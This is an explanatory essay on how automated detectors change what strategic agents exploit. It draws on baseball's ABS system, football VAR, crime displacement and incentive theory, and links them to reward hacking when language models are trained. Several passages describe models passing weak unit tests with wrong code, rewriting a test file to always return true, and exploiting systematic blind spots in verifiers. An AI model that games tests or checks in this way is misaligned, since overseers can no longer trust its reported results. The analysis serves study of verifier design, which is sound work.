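# How automated enforcement changes what strategic agents learn to exploit

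## What changes when a detector replaces a human judge?

Automated enforcement lets a device or program decide whether conduct breaks a rule or earns credit, a decision that a person used to make. In taekwondo, sensors in the fighters' protective gear register a kick to the body and the score goes up, so a fighter can learn which kicks set off the sensors. When language models are trained to write code, a program runs the model's answer against unit tests, which feed the code an input and compare its output with the expected one, and the model earns a reward if the code passes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counted about 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a common set of small Python exercises, against 105.4 in an extended version of the same tasks. With so few tests, training can favour code that passes all three but would fail some of the other hundred.

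The fighter and the model are both agents. An agent is anyone or anything, such as an athlete, a team or a model in training, whose conduct adapts to how others score it, whether or not it intends to adapt. A judge is a person who decides whether conduct breaks a rule or earns credit. A detector is a device or program that makes that decision, or supplies evidence for it, from a fixed set of signals. A violation is conduct that breaks the rule or defeats its purpose, even if no one registers it, such as a foul the referee doesn't see or a wrong program that passes its tests. A blind spot is a kind of violation that a judge or detector regularly fails to register.

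In criminology, deterrence is a fall in violations that happens because agents expect to get caught. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, describes people as weighing the benefits of a crime against its costs, and reports that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the punishment. Training a model with penalties can look like deterrence from outside because it makes the penalised kind of output rarer, but the model does not weigh benefits and costs before each answer.

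Displacement is a shift from violations that the judge or detector catches to ones it misses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or offence. Changes of tactic and offence matter most in sport and model training. Defenders change the offence when they switch from late tackles to shirt-pulling, and change the tactic when they keep pulling shirts but only while the referee is watching the ball. The Center also describes the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which offences that the new measure did not target also fall.

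### How judges and detectors differ

A human official has two eyes and one viewpoint, as Lemire (2025) noted in Sports Business Journal, while the Hawk-Eye camera system used in tennis and many other sports tracks a ball to within a fifth of an inch. But a detector measures only what its designers chose to measure, and that choice can be difficult. Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone, the space a pitch must cross to count as a strike, as a three-dimensional box over home plate, but in practice umpires call a more rounded zone. Major League Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) uses a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. According to the league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), early tests with a zone at the front of the plate counted slow curveballs that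 landed in the dirt as strikes, which nobody who watches baseball would accept. The league therefore departed from its written rule to get calls that people would recognise.

Detectors are also more consistent. The umpires' zone changes with the count, the type of pitch and the umpire, a league executive told Lemire, whereas the ABS zone for a given batter stays the same. An umpire who misjudges a low pitch in the second inning may well get the same pitch right in the fifth. Consistency is usually a detector's selling point, but it also lets an agent who finds a gap rely on it. Zhang notes that a test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time.

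A detector may cover nearly every incident but only one kind of conduct. In the 2025 spring training trial, ABS tracked all but four of 88,534 pitches. According to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026), the offside system for the 2026 World Cup measures where players stand, but officials still decide whether an offside player who never touches the ball has interfered with play, for instance by blocking the goalkeeper's view.

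Officials also have discretion, which allows for both common sense and favouritism. Under The FA's *Law 5 The Referee* (2026), the English edition of football's rule on refereeing, the referee decides by opinion and by the "spirit of the game", and may let play continue after a foul if stopping it would hurt the fouled side. Many people want to keep this latitude. Jones and Levy (2018), in *Sporting Chances*, studied American football, baseball, golf and tennis and traced resistance to automated officiating to six values people see in imperfect enforcement: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity. In Popular Science's *Before trying robot judges, let’s learn from robot referees*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo compared this latitude with the enforcement of jaywalking laws. Jaywalking was illegal in both Seattle and New York at the time, but was much less likely to bring a penalty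 in New York.

For strategic agents, the more important use of discretion may be against tricks that nobody foresaw. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2026/27* (2026) includes a general offence of unsporting behaviour, so a football referee can caution a player for a new kind of cheating the first time it appears. A fixed detector has no such category. The small environment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test for its solution in another, and it can edit both. If it rewrites the test to always return "true", it passes. The test cannot detect this, though a person who opened the file would probably see the problem in seconds.

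### Who has the final word

In some settings, the machine makes the decision. Many tennis tournaments now use automatic line calls on every shot, and Korea's professional baseball league has automated all ball and strike calls since 2024. Unit tests in model training are another example, since nobody looks at the millions of individual results.

In a second arrangement, which Major League Baseball adopted for the 2026 season, the machine reviews human calls. The umpire calls every pitch, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal to ABS. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. During the 2025 trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches and won 52.2% of those challenges, so the machine changed roughly 1.4% of calls. The umpire's own strike zone still decided the rest, so pitchers had reason to keep studying it. Umpires also adapt to review.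 The economist David Almog and colleagues found that tennis umpires' overall mistake rate fell by 8% after Hawk-Eye review arrived, although some mistakes became more common, according to Communications of the ACM.

Video review in football gives referees more information and a second chance to decide, but people still do the judging. The video assistant referee (VAR) is a current or former referee who watches replays and may step in only over a "clear and obvious error" or a "serious missed incident" concerning goals, penalties, red cards, mistaken identity or, where a competition opts for it, corner kicks. The referee on the pitch makes the final decision. IFAB, the body that writes the rules, separates factual questions, such as whether the ball went out, from subjective ones, such as the force of a tackle. The VAR's information is usually enough to settle factual questions, but the protocol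 recommends that the referee watch the replay on a screen for subjective ones.

Semi-automated offside is the exception. Software tracks the ball and the players' limbs and produces an alert when an attacker in an offside position receives the ball. At the 2022 World Cup, video officials checked the moment of the kick and the offside line by hand before telling the referee. The 2026 version sends alerts for clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch. Ingenia's *Football by numbers* puts the threshold for the audio alert at 10 centimetres, down from 50 in an earlier version, and says the assistant referee can still choose whether to raise the flag. A drop in offsides after video review was introduced would therefore be evidence of something rather different from a drop in fouls.

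### Errors that an agent can use

Both judges and detectors make mistakes, and a strategic agent cares whether it can influence them. Random errors don't depend on anything the agent controls, while systematic errors are associated with some feature of its conduct, which it may learn to produce or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) formally define this distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for programs that mark a model's answers. Let V(x, y) be the mark for answer y to question x, and V*(x, y) the mark that a perfect checker would give. Errors are random if, for a given value of V*, the chance of a wrong mark is the same for every question and answer, and systematic if that chance varies with the question and answer.

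A detector's error rate, measured before agents have adapted to it, may be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. A checker that reverses one verdict in five at random gives a model no pattern to learn, so the rate holds steady during training. When the errors are systematic, the rate can rise or fall as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. Egashira and colleagues constructed one such checker, which accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", a pattern that is easy to learn.

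Detectors can also miss violations or penalise honest or correct conduct, and both mistakes are common in test suites for code. Zhang cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) examined 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of real software repairs, and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them could reject a correct fix. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models accepted the correct patches and also rejected the incorrect ones.

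The usual labels for these errors are easy to misread because "positive" means different things in different papers. In papers on answer checkers, it means that the checker accepted the answer, so a false positive is accepting a wrong answer. In papers on lie detectors, it means that the detector flagged a lie, so a false positive is flagging an honest statement.

| | Papers on answer checkers | Papers on lie detectors |
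|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | false positive (wrong answer accepted) | false negative (lie not flagged) |
| False alarm | false negative (correct answer rejected) | false positive (honest answer flagged) |

### Recorded and committed violations

Nobody has a complete list of violations. What leagues and laboratories have is a record of the ones somebody or something caught, and the record depends on two quantities at once:

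recorded violations = violations committed × share caught

Suppose players commit 100 violations and officials catch half, so 50 are recorded. A better detector then catches three quarters, and players respond by committing only 80, of which 60 are recorded. Recorded violations have risen by a fifth even though actual violations have fallen by a fifth. At the new detection rate, actual violations would have to fall by more than a third, to below 67, before the recorded number dropped.

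The error can go the other way. Suppose there are the same 100 violations, with 50 on record, and the new detector catches 90% of one kind of violation and none of another. If agents shift until they commit 40 of the first kind and 60 of the second, the record drops to 36 even though there are still 100 violations.

In the 1999–2000 National Hockey League season, some games had one referee and others had two. In *And a Hockey Game Broke Out*, Heckelman and Yates (2003) estimated the second referee's effect on penalties called separately from its effect on infractions committed. They found that the second referee increased enforcement but did not significantly deter players from breaking the rules. Anyone who looked only at penalty counts might have concluded that the second referee led players to commit more fouls. One possible explanation for the lack of deterrence is that many hockey fouls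 are impulsive, so a higher chance of a penalty would do little to prevent them.

Displacement is even harder to count, because it shifts offending towards things that aren't recorded. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 crime-prevention evaluations, which found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers looked for it and diffusion of benefits in 27%. This is good evidence that offenders don't always move on. But the Center adds that the figures may undercount displacement, since offenders may switch to offences that are harder to detect. This kind of switch is the concern in sport and in model training.

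### How reward trains a language model

A language model produces text by sampling, so it can give many different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, uses this variation. The model produces several answers to a question, something scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with new questions. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs.

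Egashira and colleagues describe a common family of training methods in which each answer is scored against the other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. This number determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If one of the two passes came from a trick, training reinforces the trick as strongly as the genuine solution. When all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

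The score can come from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second model, trained on human preferences to score outputs in place of people. A verifier is an automatic check, such as an answer key, a test suite or a judging model, that sets the reward. Both stand in for the true reward, the score an output would get from a check that measured exactly what the designer wants. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a very simple example of a verifier whose reward differs from the true reward. The task is to replace every digit in a string according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the end of the answer, so an answer with only the ending right earns the same reward as a fully correct one.

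A common precaution is the KL penalty, which penalises a model during training for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The model maximises its reward minus a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour, good and bad. If β is zero, the model maximises the reward alone. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty, and Zhang trained without it.

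Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving the intended goal, or at its expense. Researchers define its boundary differently, so their counts differ. Khalifa and colleagues call a single attempt a hack if it passes the test without solving the puzzle. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the term to a whole policy whose measured reward rises while the true objective falls. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the commands themselves show the purpose, such as editing the program that collects the scores. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment look like honest attempts that slipped past weak tests. Every one is a missed violation, but they would count as hacks under the first definition and not under the third.

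Measured reward can differ from true reward, much as the number of penalties called can differ from the number of fouls committed. Most training runs show only measured reward, because a perfect check is too expensive or does not exist. Many experiments on reward hacking therefore use toy problems in arithmetic or digit replacement, where a second, exact check can score every answer without influencing the training.

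## When does better detection produce compliance, and when does it move the violation?

The standard economic account of deterrence treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For an agent facing a judge or detector, the condition can be written as

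g(1 − p) − fp > h

where g is the gain from a violation that passes, f the penalty for one that doesn't, p the chance of getting caught and h the payoff from compliance. The left side is the average payoff from a violation. It equals h when p = (g − h)/(g + f), and above that detection rate the agent does better to comply.

In Becker's model, a convicted offender keeps the gain and the penalty is added on top. In this version, a caught offender loses the gain too, as usually happens in sport and model training, where the referee disallows the goal or the verifier withholds the reward. This makes detection a much stronger deterrent. With a gain of 2, a penalty of 1 and a payoff of 1 for compliance, an agent that kept its gain when caught would break the rule at any detection rate below 100%, while an agent that lost it would break the rule only at rates below one third.

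Becker allowed for substitution between offences only in passing. In his model, the number of offences a person commits depends on the chance of conviction, the punishment and a catch-all variable. In a footnote, he includes the conviction rates and punishments for competing offences in that variable. Displacement depends on these rates and punishments, so studying it requires a separate detection rate for each kind of violation.

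### A detector with one blind spot

Suppose there are ten kinds of violation, all with the payoffs above, which were also used in an experiment that trained language models with a lie detector. A human judge catches half of the violations of each kind. A detector replaces the judge and catches 95% of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. Its average across the ten kinds is 86.5%, which looks like a large improvement over the judge's 50%.

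| | Detection rate | Average payoff from violating | Payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, any kind | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Detector, each of nine kinds | 95% | −0.85 | 1 |
| Detector, tenth kind | 10% | 1.7 | 1 |
| Detector, a kind picked at random | 86.5% | about −0.6 | 1 |

The agent complies under the judge, even though the judge makes far more mistakes than the detector, because those mistakes are random and the agent can't exploit them. The detector's mistakes are systematic, so an agent that knows it misses the tenth kind of violation commits that kind every time.

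An agent that cannot tell the kinds of violation apart faces the average detection rate, expects to lose about 0.6 from a violation, and complies. It could experiment, but each try at one of the nine well-policed kinds leaves it 1.85 worse off, on average, than complying would. If it tries all nine once, it loses nearly 17, and it needs about two dozen violations of the tenth kind to make up for that loss. Two dozen attempts are a lot for an athlete in competition, but a model in training makes far more than that.

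Switching may also involve a loss, such as the weeks a fighter spends practising a new kick. The tenth kind of violation yields 0.7 more than compliance, so the agent will comply if switching loses it more than 0.7 per violation. A one-off loss deters less because the agent can spread it over every later use, so a loss of 7 is recovered after ten violations.

Raising the nine good detection rates from 95% to 99% would change nothing, since the agent has already stopped committing those kinds of violation. Raising the tenth rate from 10% to 34% would make the agent comply. Raising the penalty from 1 to more than 8 would too, but the larger penalty would also fall on anyone the detector flagged by mistake. Some blind spots are harmless because the violations in them are worth too little to the agent. If the tenth kind brought a gain of 1.2 instead of 2, the agent would comply even at a 10%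 detection rate.

The judge in this example is unrealistically even-handed, because real officials have blind spots too. If an official already missed most violations of the tenth kind, agents would have been committing them before the detector arrived. Automation moves violations when it opens a new gap in enforcement or closes the one agents were using.

### Car thieves and importers

Car theft offers a fairly direct test of whether it matters that agents can tell protected targets from unprotected ones. LoJack is a small radio device hidden in a car so that the car can be tracked after a theft. In Mexico, Ford fitted it to certain models in four states, and its distributors advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to estimate that the theft risk for protected cars fell by 48%. On average, thieves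 took 119 fewer protected cars a year but 22 more of the same models in states without LoJack, which offset about 18% of the reduction. They did not clearly turn to other models, perhaps because many were stealing to order or for parts.

In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, linked it to a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller fall in the rest of the state. Owners without LoJack also benefited, because any car might have had it. The contrast with Mexico fits the worked example, but the two studies cover different countries and use different methods, so secrecy may not explain all of it. Even in Mexico, most of the prevented thefts were not replaced by other thefts in the insurers' records.

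A customs reform in the Philippines was less encouraging, because importers shifted to another way of avoiding duty. In 1990 the government required pre-shipment inspections of goods from nine countries, but exempted shipments with a declared value below $5,000. Smugglers split their cargo into small batches to stay under the limit, which the government lowered to $2,500 in May and $500 in November. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) compared imports from the nine countries with imports from everywhere else and found that importers used small shipments less to avoid duty but sent more goods through duty-exempt export processing zones. The shift amounted to 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance had stayed the same, though this does not show that it did. A count of small shipments alone would have made the reform look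 successful.

Yang explains the shift with a model in which each smuggling method has a fixed cost, F, for things like forged papers or a front company, and a running cost that rises with the share of goods smuggled. If an importer owes T in tariffs and smuggles a share s, the net benefit is

Ts − cs² − F

where c sets the running cost. The best share is T/2c, and it yields T²/4c − F. Suppose the first method has c = 10 and no fixed cost, and the second has c = 8 and a fixed cost of 1. An importer who owes 10 prefers the first method and smuggles half the goods. A crackdown then raises the first method's c to 15. The importer switches to the second method and, having paid the fixed cost, smuggles 62.5%. An importer who owes only 5 finds the second method too expensive, stays with the first, and cuts the smuggled share from 25% to about 17%.

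The same crackdown therefore deters the small importer and makes the large one behave worse. Yang's data support the part of this claim about stakes, since displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. But the data include only goods that passed through formal customs, so they exclude any smuggling that avoided customs.

### Effort that nobody measures

Becker's agent decides whether to break a rule, but an agent can also do damage within the rules by neglecting whatever nobody measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem using the example of paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Teachers may work harder, or they may spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they can drill the basic skills on the test.

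In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises in a straight line with measured performance, and the worker divides effort between tasks. Suppose the employer can measure the first task but not the second. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of slightly more effort on each. The best bonus rate for the first task is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

scaled down to allow for the risk that noisy measurement imposes on the worker. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the second task becomes costly in its own right. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the employer can ignore the second task when setting the bonus. If they compete for the same hours, the bonus should be smaller, and the best rate may be zero or even negative.

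"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) includes an example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder puts no effort into those. The builder can move effort freely between speed and these unmeasured qualities. Under these assumptions, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would draw all of the builder's effort into speed. This holds even if the owner can measure the finishing date perfectly.

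The result holds only if the builder will do some work without a bonus, so Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point. They support the theory with evidence on which contracts firms choose. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent agents on commission was how hard managers thought it was to measure individual sales. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows workers moving effort from one task to another.

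The theory adds a cause of displacement that the compliance inequality leaves out. An automated sensor that awards points may draw effort towards whatever triggers it, even if no other violation becomes easier to get away with. The remedy of a fixed wage is harder to apply in model training, where it would mean giving every answer the same reward. The model would learn nothing from that, so it would help only if the model already behaved well enough.

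### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists call a similar problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and may change its features at a cost that both sides know. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant changes its features only if it can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

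In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils by the number of books at home. Parents can then buy books that nobody reads. Suppose each book costs 0.02 on the game's scale, so that a family will buy up to 99 to get in. A school that wants families with more than 100 books can set the bar at 200, which is just out of reach for everyone else. The rule now sorts families correctly, but many of the families it was meant to admit must buy books they don't need.

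Hardt and colleagues show that the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a fairly simple structure, as they do with books. For general costs, even approximating the optimal rule is computationally intractable. They also warn against relying on secrecy, because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had the costs partly wrong.

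A pupil who studies for an exam changes their features to get a better result, but they also improve, whereas the analysis so far treats every change the Contestant makes as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a scoring rule can get agents to improve. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the features those actions produce, and computes a score from them.

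In their classroom example, the features are a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If the grade depended on only one of the marks, a student would gain more from cheating or copying than from studying. But if each mark counts for half of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying raises the grade at least as much as either alternative as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

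Now suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student can gain the same points with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further, so no weights on the marks can make studying worthwhile.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general. They define substitutability, written κ, as the smallest amount of effort, of any kind, that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of the effort the evaluator wants. It cannot exceed 1, since the wanted effort can always replace itself. If κ is below 1, the agent will put no effort into the wanted action under any monotone rule, meaning a rule that never lowers a score because a feature went up. This is the case in the second classroom, where κ is two thirds. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features will make the wanted action the agent's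 best choice. The agent's effort budget affects which weights work but not whether any do.

Adding measures can turn gaming into compliance, even if the evaluator catches no one cheating, when honest work raises all the measures and each shortcut raises only one. It can fail when one shortcut raises several. Suppose an evaluator wants two kinds of honest work, each of which adds 3 points an hour to a different measure, and a shortcut adds 2 points an hour to both. An agent that splits an hour evenly between the two kinds of work gains 1.5 points on each measure, but the shortcut gains the same points in 45 minutes. The evaluator can encourage one kind of honest work by ignoring the other measure, but cannot get both kinds.

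The proof assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, that all agents are alike and that each optimises perfectly. It also doesn't settle what happens when the output must be pass or fail, as it is for many verifiers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass/fail rules and to agents who don't fully understand the rule. The impossibility half of the theorem covers only monotone rules, so it doesn't apply when an examiner investigates suspiciously high marks.

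*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who face a pass mark and can choose either improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulation, which takes less effort but may not work. In the model, agents just short of the mark choose to manipulate. Moving the mark changes which agents are close to it, but the overall pattern of improvement and manipulation depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works.

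### Agents that do not calculate

These models mostly assume that the agent finds its best response. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes a Contestant who always best-responds. Becker was more cautious, and wrote that his approach did not require perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. It does require people to respond to the chance of getting caught, but they may learn that chance slowly or ignore it in the heat of a game, as the hockey players with a second referee may have done.

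A language model can learn through training to commit the same violation a calculating agent would choose, without calculating anything. If seven of its eight answers to a question are honest and earn 1, and the eighth is an undetected violation that earns 2, the violation gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest answer gets about −0.4. If the detector had caught the violation, that answer would have earned −1 and an advantage of about −2.6. Over many questions, training discourages the nine well-policed kinds of violation and reinforces the tenth.

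Unlike a calculating agent, the model must happen to produce a violation of the tenth kind before training can reinforce it, however much reward it would earn. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes every condition an agent could be in as a state, and distinguishes the states that pass the test, the states the agent can reach with its available effort, and the states that society values. The blind spots that matter are states that pass and are within reach but have no value. A KL penalty lowers the net reward for behaviour that was rare in the reference model, so in effect it shrinks the reachable set, much as a switching cost does.

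### Predictions

The theory predicts that coverage matters more than accuracy. A detector that raises the detection rate for every violation worth committing should reduce the total. One that covers only some kinds should reduce those, while the others hold steady or increase. To test this, researchers need to count violations the detector was not built to catch, using replays, injuries or a second, stricter check. If the uncovered kinds also fall, then agents are responding to something broader than the detection rate for each kind. Criminologists have recorded such declines, which they call diffusion of benefits.

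When several violations are equally rewarding, an agent should choose the one least likely to be detected among those it can carry out. Two detectors with the same average accuracy could therefore have opposite effects, and a small improvement where detection is weakest should achieve more than a large one elsewhere. Average accuracy, which developers usually publish, would be a poor guide to what agents do.

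Where switching is hard, agents should comply more, or take longer to move. Those with the most at stake should move first, as the importers did. When switching is hard, agents can also comply in places without a detector. *Compliance Behavior under Surveillance* (Trestcov, 2022) found that footballers from leagues with video review also fouled less in international competitions that lacked it, and suggested that switching between a "soft" and an "aggressive" style from match to match may be too hard.

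Agents that can experiment easily should find a detector's blind spots more often, and they should shift more of their violations there as they gain experience. Compliance measured in a detector's first few weeks may therefore not last. Early measurements could also understate compliance, if agents underestimate a new detector until it has caught them a few times. Language models in training should be the quickest to find a gap, because they make many attempts and receive a score for each. Athletes get fewer tries, but they can watch one another and practise on the same equipment. Unpredictable testing should slow both down, since what an agent learned from the last test may not apply to the next.

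## What do players exploit in human officials, and what does machine review take away?

Some violations get past officials because nobody can see them. Race walkers must keep contact with the ground, but the rule bans only a loss of contact visible to the human eye, and roadside judges work without video. Most elite walkers leave the ground between steps. High-speed recordings of top races typically show flights of 30 to 50 milliseconds, and judges rarely notice one shorter than about 40. A walker moving at 15 kilometres an hour covers about 17 centimetres in 40 milliseconds.

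Race walkers obey the rule as written if both feet leave the ground too briefly for anyone to see, though this defeats the point of a walking race. Shoe sensors would therefore change the rule as well as its enforcement. Penalizing every flight they detected would disqualify most of an elite field, so the sport would have to set a permitted flight time. Walkers could then train to stay just under it. In 2019 the governing body planned to introduce insole sensors from 2021, but judges at the 2024 Olympics still worked by eye.

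Breaststroke has a clearer rule, but judges on the pool deck struggle to see when swimmers break it. After the start and each turn, a swimmer may take one dolphin kick, a whip of both legs together, before the normal stroke begins. Extra kicks add speed, and the splash makes them hard to count. Cameron van der Burgh of South Africa won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics in world-record time, then told the Sydney Morning Herald that he had taken extra kicks, that other swimmers did the same and that anyone who didn't would fall behind. He favoured underwater cameras. The sport's federation has since let officials use underwater video at major championships. Because the rule already specified the number of kicks, officials could use the video to enforce it without redefining the offence.

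### Stealing strikes

Baseball players can influence how an umpire judges a pitch. When a batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The umpire stands behind the catcher, who can catch a pitch just outside the zone and ease the glove inwards so that the pitch looks like a strike. Players call this pitch framing. It breaks no rule, though getting a strike for a pitch outside the zone defeats the zone's purpose. Good framing also stops the umpire from calling a real strike a ball.

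Baseball Savant's *Catcher framing*, a page on the league's statistics site, values each extra strike at 0.125 runs. That is small, but a catcher receives thousands of pitches a season. FanGraphs' *The Relationship Between Framing and Blocking* credits Patrick Bailey with a league-best 25 runs from framing, and the best catcher at blocking, or stopping pitches that bounce, with five. At 0.125 runs per strike, Bailey's total equals about 200 extra strikes. It is worth roughly two and a half wins, and few other defensive skills could contribute as much.

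Batters could shrink the traditional strike zone by crouching, because it depended on their stance. Baseball's automated system, ABS, instead sets the zone from the player's standing height, measured without cleats. A batter who squats now gains nothing, and may misjudge pitches because the zone sits higher against his body than he is used to. His measured height matters instead, and Porat-Gibsh (2026), in *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?*, mentions reports that a few players' measurements shifted slightly during the season, and their zones changed accordingly.

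### Two challenges a game

Under the 2026 rules, a team that has lost both of its challenges gets one more for each extra inning. Players must appeal immediately and without help. Broadcasters no longer mark on screen whether a pitch was a ball or a strike, so that nobody can relay the answer to the field. Umpires decide whether an appeal came in time, and TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) reported that some managers complained that certain crews allowed a longer delay than others.

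The ABS zone is smaller than the one umpires used to call. At its extremes, the umpires' zone ran from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height, while the ABS zone runs from 27% to 53.5%. For a batter six feet tall, the top comes down by about an inch and a half and the bottom rises by two inches. UmpScorecards, a site that grades umpires, treats this as a new definition of a strike. It adopted the ABS zone for new games and left its older data alone (*Automated Balls and Strikes*, 2026), so its accuracy figures from before and after the change measure umpires against different zones.

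Players made 10,557 challenges in the first full season, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The table compares that season with Newsday's figures for the 2025 spring training trial and with a mid-June snapshot from Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

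| | Spring 2025 trial | 2026, to mid-June | 2026, full season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 1,182 | 4,452 | 10,557 |
| Calls overturned | 52.2% | 53.3% | 54% |
| Catchers' success | 56% | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters' success | 50% | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers' success | 41% | 34.8% | 40% |

Catchers have the best view and pitchers probably the worst. Several teams told their pitchers not to challenge, and pitchers made only about 2% of the challenges up to June. The overall success rate rose only from 53.3% in that period to 54.3% for the rest of the season, which suggests that players did not get much better at spotting wrong calls. In October, the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reported that batters had done better with challenges in the playoffs than in the regular season.

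A success rate is a poor measure of skill, however, because a good challenge can be a long shot. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a formula for how sure a player should be before challenging:

required confidence = 0.2 / (0.2 + r)

Here r is the number of runs the team would gain if the call changed, and 0.2 is in effect the number of runs it gives up by losing a challenge. A player needs to be only 40% sure if r is 0.3, but 80% sure if r is 0.05.

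In the June data, players took bigger risks when more was at stake. They won 58.9% of their challenges on the first pitch to a batter, but only 38.3% with three balls and two strikes, when the next ball or strike ends the turn. Teams with both challenges left won 60.2% in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth. A challenge is worth nothing after the game, so it makes sense to use one on a doubtful pitch near the end.

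Teams differed in how freely they challenged. By May, Minnesota had made 124 challenges and Boston 63. Arizona asked its players not to challenge in the first five innings unless they were certain, and by early July it had the third-best success rate in the league and was tied for the fewest challenges. According to the Associated Press story, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges over the season, while Cleveland lost a net 13.4. The gap is worth about three wins, although Cleveland and several other teams that challenged badly still made the playoffs.

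### Does framing survive?

Framing lost some of its value. Using FanGraphs' model, TSN compared the league's 30 best framers in 2025 with the 30 best in the first weeks of 2026. The top 30's average fell from 0.704 to 0.565 runs per 100 innings, a drop of nearly 20%. The 2026 figure is early, and luck tends to inflate the averages of early-season leaders, so the real drop may have been larger. The best catchers still gained a good deal from framing.

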